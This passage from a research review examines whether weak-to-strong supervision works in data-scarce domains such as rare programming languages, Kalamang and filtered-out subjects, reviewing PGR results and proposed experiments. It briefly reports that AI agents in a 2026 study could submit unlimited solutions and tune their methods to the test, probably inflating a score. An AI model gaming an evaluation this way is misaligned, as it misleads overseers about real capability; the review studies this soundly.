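The largest model leads the smallest of these by an average of 18 points in the four languages Chou and colleagues class as popular and 21 points in the four they class as low-resource. The lead varies widely within each group: it is 9 points in Python and 26 in Java, which are popular, and 4 in TypeScript and 39 in Racket, which are low-resource. Comparing only Python and Racket would therefore suggest that scarcity widens the gap far more than the averages show. With thinking turned off, moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters added about 4 points in Python and 5 in Racket.

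Chou and colleagues' problem selection further complicates the comparison. They discarded any problem that a mid-sized model solved in all ten attempts, which removed about a quarter of the Python problems. That model was poor at rare languages, so more easy problems remained in those languages, and Chou and colleagues suggest that this is why model size seems to matter more there. The filtering probably doesn't explain the difference between Python and Racket. Both Qwen3 models would have solved most of the discarded Python problems, so restoring them would further narrow the gap between the two models in Python.

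### Skills from familiar languages

Some tasks in a new language require hardly any knowledge of it. For example, one of the easier problems Giagnorio and colleagues used was to compute the volume of a cube in MoonBit. The prompt supplied the first line of the function, and the rest looks the same in Java. On two sets of such simple problems, the models solved between 5% and 20% of the Gleam and MoonBit tasks. Lua's greater similarity to Python may also explain why three of the four models did better on the hard problems in Lua than in R, even though R has almost twice as many repositories.

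Esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, are much less similar to common languages. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models the documentation for five such languages and 80 short problems. The best models solved every problem in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any esoteric language, even with five attempts and error messages between attempts. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point. By contrast, in earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, examples had raised accuracy from 17% to 31%.

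These low scores depended heavily on how the models had to work. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used the same problems in four of the five languages, but ran the models as agents that could write files and run code without limit. The agents could submit up to three answers to each problem, and saw only how many hidden tests each answer passed. GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems, so these languages are no longer hard for the strongest agents.

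The gap between models changed just as much. With one attempt and no examples, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.9% across the four languages and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.9%. As an agent, Kimi solved 11.3%, so a gap of one point became a gap of 88. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects, the two models score 78% and 77%. Anthropic's Claude models also spread out:

| Claude model | SWE-bench Verified | Four esoteric languages | Brainfuck alone |
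|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 80.0% |

SWE-bench uses different tasks, so the spread isn't strictly comparable. Anthropic also doesn't disclose the sizes of these models. But clearly an unfamiliar language doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between strong and weak models.

Much of the lead in Brainfuck came from skill in ordinary languages. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it by hand. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse working code, while in Brainfuck it would have had to keep track of every position itself.

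When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Haiku had solved 4, so the ban removed about 60% of Opus's lead over it. JavaScript worked almost as well as Python for writing the generators, as did Rust for GPT-5.4, so the agents needed a familiar language, but it didn't have to be Python.

A model can also have carried-over skill that its first score doesn't show. Sonnet initially solved only 12 Brainfuck problems, not many more than Haiku's 4, and written advice to use generators didn't raise Sonnet's score. A small library of Python code for building generators, with no solutions to any of the problems, raised it to 64, the same as Opus. Haiku reached only 7 with the library.

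The agents' developers don't publish their training data, but the agents may have seen some of these languages in training, since Brainfuck at least has a couple of thousand tagged repositories on GitHub. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the high scores, though, because the same GPT-5.4 model solved almost nothing in a single attempt.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

The Kalamang test, Machine Translation from One Book, better isolates learning from examples. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a model receives a grammar book, 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences, and a word list, and must translate new sentences. The original test relied on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without changing its weights. Good results suggested that models could learn a language from a linguist's explanations, as a person might.

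Aycock and colleagues checked this by separating the book's example sentences and their translations from its grammar explanations and giving Gemini each part alone.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Kalamang into English | English into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 27.5 | 22.6 |

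The examples alone gave nearly all of the whole book's benefit, at less than a fifth of its length. The whole book was still slightly better for translating into Kalamang, which Aycock and colleagues attribute to the extra words it contains. Across their prompts, the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that. The test has only 100 sentences. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of explanations. Summaries of grammatical features did help Gemini with tasks directly about grammar, such as spotting a sentence with its words out of order.

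When Aycock and colleagues supplied the Kalamang word list, the book's examples and 400 more sentence pairs, Gemini's score for translating into English rose from 12.7 to 46.6, and Llama's rose from 12.5 to 31.3. Prior knowledge of Kalamang can't explain the improvement, because the models had almost none. The gap between the two models also grew from 0.2 points to about 15. Some of that gap may reflect better English or better handling of long prompts, which are skills the models already had, so the experiment doesn't completely separate existing skills from faster learning.

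A model that is better at in-context learning may not be better after fine-tuning, which weak-to-strong experiments usually rely on. Fine-tuning Gemini on the book's sentence pairs gave results 6 to 12 points worse than putting the same pairs in the prompt. Fine-tuning worked much better for a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model, which scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 into English after training on the same pairs. Gemini scored 26.6 and 33.1 with the pairs in its prompt. A small model with the right skill from earlier training can therefore match a larger general model in a rare domain.

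The programming results also favour examples, though less clearly. In Gleam and MoonBit, five samples of relevant code beat passages from the documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues got the best results by further pretraining the model on all the suitable public code and documentation they could find, which came to 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. This raised scores on the hard problems from about 1% to about 15%, and to more than 25% once they had restored the model's ability to follow instructions. Even a very rare language can offer enough material to teach a model something, but the material soon runs out, which may limit how well the model can do.

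### When the teaching material is poor too

The Kalamang examples were correct, and the interpreters that ran the agents' code made no mistakes. A weak supervisor in a rare language would be much less reliable. Its unreliability matters less when the student already has the skill. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge that was not fluent in Norwegian could still guide the training of a model that was, because the model had become fluent from Norwegian text in pretraining. A model would not start with that fluency in a language with almost no text.

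*Weakly Supervised POS Taggers Perform Poorly on Truly Low-Resource Languages* (Kann, Lacroix and Søgaard, 2020) shows how badly imperfect supervision can work in such languages. It examines programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Earlier researchers had trained these programs from dictionaries instead of hand-labelled sentences, and reported accuracies above 80%. Their methods were meant for languages with few resources, but they had mostly tested them on well-documented languages with large dictionaries.

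Kann and colleagues tried the approach on 15 genuinely low-resource languages, including Amharic, Faroese and Buryat. They labeled each training word with the parts of speech of its English translations. The best method averaged 42% accuracy, compared with 24% for calling every word a noun. They then ran two of their methods on German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The two methods averaged 43% and 50% with equally poor material, and 72% and 77% with better dictionaries and cleaner text. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poor supervision rather than from the languages themselves.

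These methods predate today's language models, and Kann and colleagues deliberately left out pretrained models, so the accuracies are weak evidence of what a modern student could do. It is still easy to make the mistake of testing on languages that are not really rare. Studies of code generation classify R as low-resource, although it has nearly a million public repositories and o3-mini solves 80% of the hard problems in it. A weak-to-strong result in R would be poor evidence about a language like Gleam, where the student would know less and the supervisor's labels would probably be far worse.

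## Weak-to-strong results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

An obvious test of scarcity would be to run the same weak-to-strong experiment in Python and in a rarer language like Gleam, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. Most existing experiments use tasks that pretraining covers well, and those tasks differ in so many ways that we can learn little about scarcity by comparing them. A few experiments are more useful because they keep the task the same and vary how well pretraining has prepared the student for it.

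### Language questions, chess and chatbot responses

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested one family of models on three kinds of task and got very different results. The table shows the PGR they reached by simply fine-tuning the student on the supervisor's labels, along with some other differences between the tasks.

| | Language questions | Chess puzzles | Preferred chatbot response |
|---|---|---|---|
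| Likely content of pretraining data | Similar questions, some with answers | Games by players rated 1800 or higher | Plenty of conversation, probably few human ratings of it |
| Student's output | Yes or no | A chess move | A choice between two responses |
| Supervisor's labels | Probabilities | Single moves | Probabilities |
| Passes through the training examples | Up to 2 | 5 | 1 |
| PGR | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

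Familiarity with a subject doesn't seem to determine PGR. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, even though the models had seen a great deal of competent chess. The pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included chess games written as lists of moves, and OpenAI kept only games by fairly strong players. The researchers presented the puzzles in the same notation. The games didn't supply the answers directly, because they record the moves people played and a puzzle asks for the best move.

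We can't attribute the higher scores on language questions to exposure either, because the other differences in the table may matter as much. A student that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the chess moves. Labels given as probabilities show the supervisor's confidence, which a single chess move does not. Five passes through the labels also give the student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes than one or two do. People often disagree about which response is better, so even a very capable model can't predict their preferences perfectly.

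The language results might have allowed a cleaner comparison, since the 22 datasets share a format and probably differ in how much of their content leaked into pretraining. But the headline figures are medians across datasets, and the charts for individual datasets replace names with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. Readers therefore can't check whether SciQ, the science quiz Burns and colleagues gave as their example of leakage, had an unusually high PGR.

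EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public Qwen and Llama models. PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets, though it varied widely between them. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. A gap can therefore disappear when a task is too easy for both models, as well as when it is too obscure.

### Low recovery from a student that knows the subject

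The chess results also show that PGR can be low even when the student has the knowledge. Larger students solved more puzzles when Burns and colleagues trained them on correct answers, but for a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. The weak labels brought out a smaller share of the larger students' ability.

Bootstrapping raised PGR on the puzzles above what direct training had achieved, especially for the largest students. In this method, the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labels puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. The experiment used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each step, so the extra data may have contributed to the gain. But the final student had the same pretraining as before, so missing knowledge alone can't explain its low score under direct training. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on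 language questions and not at all on chatbot preferences.

PGR can fall almost to zero without any change in the student's knowledge. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to each language question stating whether the supervisor had labeled the proposed answer correct, which made the supervisor's labels trivial to imitate. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, although the students and the underlying questions were the same.

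A student may be more likely to imitate its supervisor in rare domains. EleutherAI explains weak-to-strong generalization as depending on whether the training labels or the student's prior bias has more influence. The labels match the supervisor's habits better than they match the truth, but pretraining has made the truth easier for the student to learn. If pretraining has hardly covered a subject, the student may lack that bias, and copying the supervisor would be easiest to learn.

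Even correct labels may not bring out a student's full ability if they cover only the easy part of a subject. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on the test overall, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. A weak supervisor in a rare domain would probably label the easier and better-documented cases correctly, so its correct labels might have the same limitation.

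Ordinary weak training can also fail badly when the student has to write out an answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on smaller models' solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. The student learned no mathematical reasoning from them. It did better when the strong model first rewrote the weak solutions, and better still when it trained on a capable model's solutions. School mathematics is a common subject, so scarcity can't explain the failure.

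Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the situation in a rare domain, because the supervisor had something new to teach. Four small models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, supplied answers written in a particular persona, and GPT-4o-mini had to adopt the persona while still answering accurately. Training GPT-4o-mini directly on these answers made it less accurate. Having it rewrite the answers first preserved its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. This suggests that weak labels can damage a student's better general skills, even though in theory the student can keep those skills while learning a specialised one.

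### More exposure without the answers

Burns and colleagues came closest to varying exposure alone in an experiment on chatbot preferences. Before the usual training, they familiarised the student with the material by fine-tuning it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference dataset, including the responses that people had rated worst. They left out people's judgements of which response was better.

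PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2, a large change on a task where it was usually about 0.1. The ceiling model had the same extra training, so the gain isn't merely the result of comparing a better student with an old ceiling. PGR also improved when the supervisor had the extra training. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the text may have leaked some human-level ability even without the ratings.

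The result suggests that weak labels work better when the student has trained on more text about the subject, so data scarcity could lower PGR even if it leaked nothing. But it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a rare domain. The students were already good at ordinary conversation, and the extra text came from the same dataset they were about to train on. A student that starts with almost no knowledge of a language might gain much more from extra text, or too little to matter. Training on extra text is also harder in a rare domain, because unlabelled text is scarce there too.

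Burns and colleagues' image experiment more thoroughly excluded the answers from the students' earlier training. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. The researchers kept each DINO model's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on them, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The two students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap when tested on another 10,000 photographs.

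Neither student had seen the category names before this training, so neither could have named a single category on a quiz. Both still outperformed the supervisor after training on its labels. The experiment is good evidence that a student can have a latent advantage, and that this advantage doesn't require leaked answers.

The DINO result is not evidence that the strong student's knowledge advantage survives data scarcity, because the DINO models had plenty of images to learn from and lacked only labels. A data-scarce domain has little material of any kind, including the unlabelled examples from which a model might have formed useful features.

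*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), a later study of the same image task, shows that the supervisor's quality also matters. It varied how far the AlexNet supervisor's accuracy fell below the DINO student's ceiling of about 74%. PGR was high when the supervisor was close to the ceiling and limited when it was far below. Part of the high PGR may come from dividing by a small gap. But the student's pretraining stayed the same, so it can't explain the decline with weaker supervisors. A supervisor in a rare domain is likely to be weak, so a low PGR there could reflect poor labels even if the student knows a good deal.

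Discarding some of the labels may help in that case. Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This improved results when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Labels in a rare domain may well be only about 60% accurate, but there may also be too few examples to discard most of them.

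### Students from unfinished pretraining

Yao and colleagues varied the student's pretraining much more, using snapshots saved at different points in the process. They tested the 154 snapshots of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 317 snapshots of OLMo-7B, another open model. A fully trained model from the same family, with about 1 billion parameters, supervised each snapshot. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, with one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples each for training the supervisor, training the student and testing.

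Results followed the same pattern in both families and on both datasets: early failure, then success, then a fluctuating plateau. The results are averaged over five random seeds, so the broad pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, but their result doesn't establish a threshold like the ones in the experiments with invented biographies, with a minimum of knowledge that a student needs before weak supervision works at all. The supervisor's accuracy is a fixed line on their charts, so any student that starts below the line and improves enough will cross it, even if the student's ability grows smoothly.

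The larger problem is that early snapshots are undertrained in every respect. Pythia's developers saved 11 snapshots by step 512 and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, so the first 15 snapshots cover less than 3% of pretraining. The early failures show that weak supervision works only after some pretraining, but they don't show how much of that pretraining must be about the test's subject.

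The paper provides some evidence on whether general ability is the whole explanation. For each snapshot, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on correct labels to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. They then compared how well the probe's accuracy and the model's evaluation loss each predicted the student's accuracy after weak supervision. Probe accuracy reflects features relevant to the task, while evaluation loss is a general measure of how well the model predicts text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the student's accuracy that each measurement accounts for.

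| Student and dataset | R² for the probe | R² for evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the probe predicts the student's success better than evaluation loss does, which holds in three of the four cases. If general ability alone explained that success, evaluation loss should have predicted it about as well as the probe in all four. So the student's success seems to depend partly on features relevant to the task, and those features are what a finished model would be most likely to lack in a rare domain.

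Some of the probe's success probably comes from the experiment's design, though. The student's reported accuracy comes from a linear layer trained on its frozen pretrained features, and the probe is also a linear classifier on the model's features. The main difference is that the probe learns from correct labels and the student from weak ones. A snapshot that does well with correct labels will tend to do well with fairly good weak labels too, so the correlation is weaker evidence about weak supervision than its size suggests.

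Freezing the features may also understate what weak labels can do. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on average, compared with 82% for a fully fine-tuned model. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activity. It is not known whether this would happen in a subject the model hardly knows, but the result is a reason not to treat a poor probe score before fine-tuning as final.

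### Methods that rely on the student's own judgement

Simple fine-tuning trains the student only on the supervisor's labels. Several newer methods also use the student's own predictions, which works well if the student knows the subject. In a rare domain, these methods could reinforce the student's guesses.

Burns and colleagues tested an early version called an auxiliary confidence loss. It rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. The weight on the student's predictions rises gradually at the start of training, up to three quarters of the total for the largest models. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than simple fine-tuning. EleutherAI found that the method helped its 8-billion-parameter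 student on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

In a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

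The weak and strong models were the same throughout, so the initial score of 0.23 was low because of the methods. Someone who saw only that score might have concluded that the student had little advantage over the weak model on this task. A single low PGR in a rare domain could be misread in the same way.

The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, since the agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring and so could tune their methods to the test. The researchers' tests on other tasks are more informative. They took two of the agents' methods from chat preferences and applied them to mathematics and code, where the models had to judge whether a solution was correct. They adjusted the settings but not the methods themselves.

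The best method worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before any training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. Code isn't a data-scarce domain, but of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing what happens when a student seems to know less about a subject. Because the best method still worked on code, the student must have had some knowledge to recover despite its weak initial predictions.

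Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat task. It first asks the untrained student which of two responses is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how the supervisor's reliability varies across examples, and combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction to calculate how likely each answer is to be right. The student trains on these revised labels, and its new predictions help revise them again.

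When the supervisor seems unreliable, the calculation relies on the student's predictions instead, but their signal was too weak to correct many labels. On a dataset of helpfulness preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

A stronger model should have more relevant knowledge than the 4-billion-parameter student, so missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the knowledge because they made the model choose A or B without reasoning first. They didn't test this, but it fits the evidence on rare facts, which models recall much better when they can reason before answering. Apparently, these methods can fail almost as badly when a model has a knowledge advantage that isn't elicited as when it has none.

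Some of the agents' other methods depend less on the student's existing knowledge. One trains the student first on the half of the examples that the supervisor labels with the most confidence, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68 on chat preferences, compared with 0.93 for a method that begins by searching the student's internal activity for a sign of which answer is true. If this difference holds up, the methods that do best on familiar tasks may lose the most in a rare domain. The simpler methods might then be a better choice there, although the student's ability to learn from the labels would still come from pretraining.

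### The missing test in a rare domain

None of these experiments measures a supervisor, a student and a ceiling in a low-resource language, a rare programming language or a little-documented specialist field. This direct test seems to be missing from the literature, though a less prominent study may contain it. Several papers come close, but each leaves out something essential.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* covers a suitable domain, and its scores after fine-tuning could roughly serve as a ceiling, but it has no weak supervisor. Samuel and colleagues do use one, a judge less fluent than the model it guides, but there was enough Norwegian text to give that model its advantage before the judge began guiding it.

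Giagnorio and colleagues studied Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages rare enough for this kind of experiment. Some smaller models outperformed models four times their size after further pretraining on a rare language and a step that restored their ability to follow instructions. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to which model is stronger in a rare domain. A supervisor trained on most of the available material could start out ahead of a larger student that has seen none of it.

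The same training affected small and large models differently. Restoring the larger model's ability to follow instructions reduced both its syntax errors and its logic errors. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved overall, but its syntax errors in MoonBit more than tripled, from 545 to 1,863. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had too little capacity to retain both the new syntax and the ability to follow instructions. If so, a larger student might keep an advantage in a rare language because it can learn more from training, even if neither model had any knowledge of the language at the start.

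A direct test would be fairly easy to build from existing materials. The programming problems that Giagnorio and colleagues translated cover nine languages, from Python to MoonBit, and running the code shows whether a solution is correct. Models could judge whether a given program solves a problem, as in the coding test by Wen and colleagues, rather than write programs themselves, because nearly all of a weak supervisor's Gleam programs would fail. Researchers could use the same supervisor, student and number of labels in every language, and report the student's score before training as well as the three scores that make up PGR.

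In tests of writing programs, the gap between a stronger and a weaker model was wider in moderately rare languages than in common ones, and vanished in the two newest. If judging programs follows the same pattern, the gap between supervisor and ceiling should widen from Python to languages like Haskell and then disappear in Gleam. If the gap stayed wide in Gleam, that would mean general programming skill, or quick learning from correct labels, can make up for having little knowledge of the language. The student's score on weak labels would then show whether a supervisor that barely knows Gleam can bring out that skill.

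## Ways to withhold human answers while keeping the student ahead

A test in Gleam would not control for how much each model had already read about the language. When the test uses isolated facts, researchers relying on natural scarcity also can't distinguish the student's knowledge advantage from leaked answers. They can control exposure more directly by filtering a topic out of the pretraining data, training only on text from before a certain date, or inventing a language or a set of facts. These methods are generally better than natural scarcity at keeping the answers out, but preserving the student's advantage is the harder part.

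### Filtering a topic out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological weapons for some of them. They wanted to make openly released models safer, but a weak-to-strong experiment on a withheld subject would need the same procedure. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. EleutherAI's model page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the scores with and without filtering.

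| Test | Guessing | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, all four options visible | 25% | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Biothreat questions, each answer scored separately | 25% | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 50% | 76.4% | 75.7% |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 25% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

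General ability barely changed. On the withheld subject, the filter removed all of the model's above-chance score when it scored each answer separately, but only about 8 of 18 points when the prompt listed the options. Some of the remaining points may reflect test-taking skill. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original question set, and O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The rest may come from ordinary biology that the filter left in.

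When a relevant abstract in the prompt supplied the missing knowledge, the filtered models answered almost as well as the unfiltered model. A filtered student therefore keeps its general skills and its ability to learn from what it reads, and could have an advantage on tasks where those are enough.

Filtering a subject out of the training data may leave the strong student with no advantage in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data from which they had removed individual medical tokens, rather than whole documents, while keeping biology. Their largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The filter also reduced medical ability more in larger models. By their estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted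 medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and its medical ability improved more slowly with scale than an unfiltered model's would. A good filter should therefore narrow the gap between a large student and a small supervisor in the withheld subject, which is the same problem that extreme natural scarcity causes.

Weaker filters preserve more of the student's knowledge advantage, but they also let through some of the material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents, which a filter that judges whole documents could easily miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a filter that removes only Wikipedia's biology articles with one that also removes medicine, chemistry and earth science. The wider filter removes more related material, but also the background knowledge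 a strong student would reason from. The paper's own method confines the withheld subject to designated parameters, and it removes knowledge better than filtering does when some documents have the wrong topic label.

*DETER* (2026) uses the withheld text to make a model harder to fine-tune on the subject later. That may be a useful safeguard, but it would spoil a weak-to-strong experiment by artificially lowering the student's performance ceiling.

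Filtering added less than 1% to O'Brien and colleagues' training compute. Their models are public, so researchers could reuse them instead of pretraining new ones. Training the filtered and unfiltered versions on the same supervisor's labels would show how much exposure to the subject contributes to weak-to-strong gains. The comparison would be noisy, because even the unfiltered model scores only 11 to 18 points above chance.

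### Models that stop at a date

If a model is trained only on old text, its training data cannot contain later discoveries that researchers now know about. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models of pre-1918 Polish and lists several other model families, including one with a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024.

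Text from after the cutoff date can still get into the training data. Libraries often date a journal by the year its first volume appeared. Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to volumes misdated in this way. The talkie model also has knowledge from after its cutoff, including of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations.

Such leaks look rare. When Luo and colleagues asked several date-limited models about events after their cutoffs, none gave the right year and correct details for more than 0.1% of them. But these models also failed to recall most events from before their cutoffs. The best version of Luo and colleagues' own model recalled 6.2% of them, and talkie recalled 34.5%. The models' training data could therefore contain leaked material that the test didn't detect.

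Fine-tuning can also leak the withheld answers to the student. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) treats a model as free of leakage only if both its pretraining and fine-tuning text predate the test material. Levine and colleagues admit that using a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers inevitably shaped talkie's behaviour.

The main drawback of old text is its quality, since much of it comes from error-filled scans. There is also far less of it than web text. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, or about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. Modern wording also makes test scores harder to interpret. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, their model's score rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from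 66% to 54%. A low score could therefore reflect unfamiliar English instead of ignorance of the subject.

Larger date-limited models keep an advantage. On easy school science questions, talkie scored 56%, Luo and colleagues' model 43%, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on pre-1900 text 37%, though the three also differ in training data. Levine and colleagues showed date-limited models of increasing size a few example Python programs and asked for new ones. The models improved slowly with scale, even though none of them could have read about programming. This advantage didn't come from leaked answers, but it was very small, since all the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

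Researchers can also keep a modern model and use test questions whose answers became known after it was trained. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this with models that forecast series of numbers, such as temperatures and exchange rates. The largest gain for pretrained models was on Wikipedia page views, which made up most of one model family's training data. That family outranked a rival family by much more on page views than on the other series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test removes memorised answers but not familiarity with the domain.

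They regard this familiarity as a flaw in benchmarks, but it would be useful for weak-to-strong research because the student keeps its background knowledge and lacks only the answers. This approach also doesn't require old text or new pretraining. The drawback is that the questions have to be about the future, where even a well-informed student may be unable to do much better than its supervisor.

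### Invented languages and facts

Inventing new material withholds the most for the least money, because researchers can test existing models on material that did not exist when those models trained. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) applies a cipher to constructed languages that already have grammar books and dictionaries. If a test leaks, researchers can make a new version with another cipher. Leaving the languages unciphered would be riskier, because models may well have read about them. *ConlangBench* (2026) is about constructed languages with rich traditions, and this risk applies to the better-known ones, such as Esperanto.

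For facts, *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) uses documents about fictional events, written in the style of web pages, with matching questions. The paper reports that realistic fiction is hard to produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses single statements, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and tests models with question formats that never appear in training.

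Withheld answers leak mostly when the test language resembles one the model was trained on. A cipher hides a language's words but may leave its word order intact. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work that altered real languages, and a model trained on the original would have an advantage. Answers can also leak through testing. During the pilot for *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), ChatGPT seemed to recall parts of the project weeks later, including fragments of at least one rule. Running models locally avoids this.

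Resemblance also gives the student its advantage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented biographies containing only facts that can't be derived from other facts. This prevents almost all leakage, but it also means that stronger reasoning doesn't help. The student and the supervisor start out equally ignorant in such a domain by design, so the student can be ahead only if researchers give it an advantage.

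### Giving only the student material from the domain

Researchers can withhold human answers and still keep the student ahead by continuing its pretraining on unlabelled text from a rare or invented domain that the supervisor never sees. The supervisor learns the task from a limited number of correct labels, as usual. The student then knows more about the domain than the supervisor does, without having seen anyone perform the test task.

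Burns and colleagues did something similar when they raised PGR with unlabelled conversations, though their students already knew the subject well. Awano and Suzuki interpret that step as concentrating the student's generated text on the task. In their theorem, the degree of concentration limits how accurately the student can learn the task, so loosely related text might not help much.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) suggests how large an advantage this could create. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 455 million tokens of synthetic text derived from a collection of documents. The model's closed-book accuracy on four-option questions about the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, and each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points. Simply rephrasing the documents worked much less well, apparently because the rephrased text was not varied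 enough.

A rare domain may not have enough text for continued pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers they had removed, and the models still did worse on the biothreat questions than the unfiltered one. A model can generate extra text about invented facts, but one that hardly knows a rare language can't write varied text in it. Even so, continued pretraining takes far less compute than pretraining from scratch.

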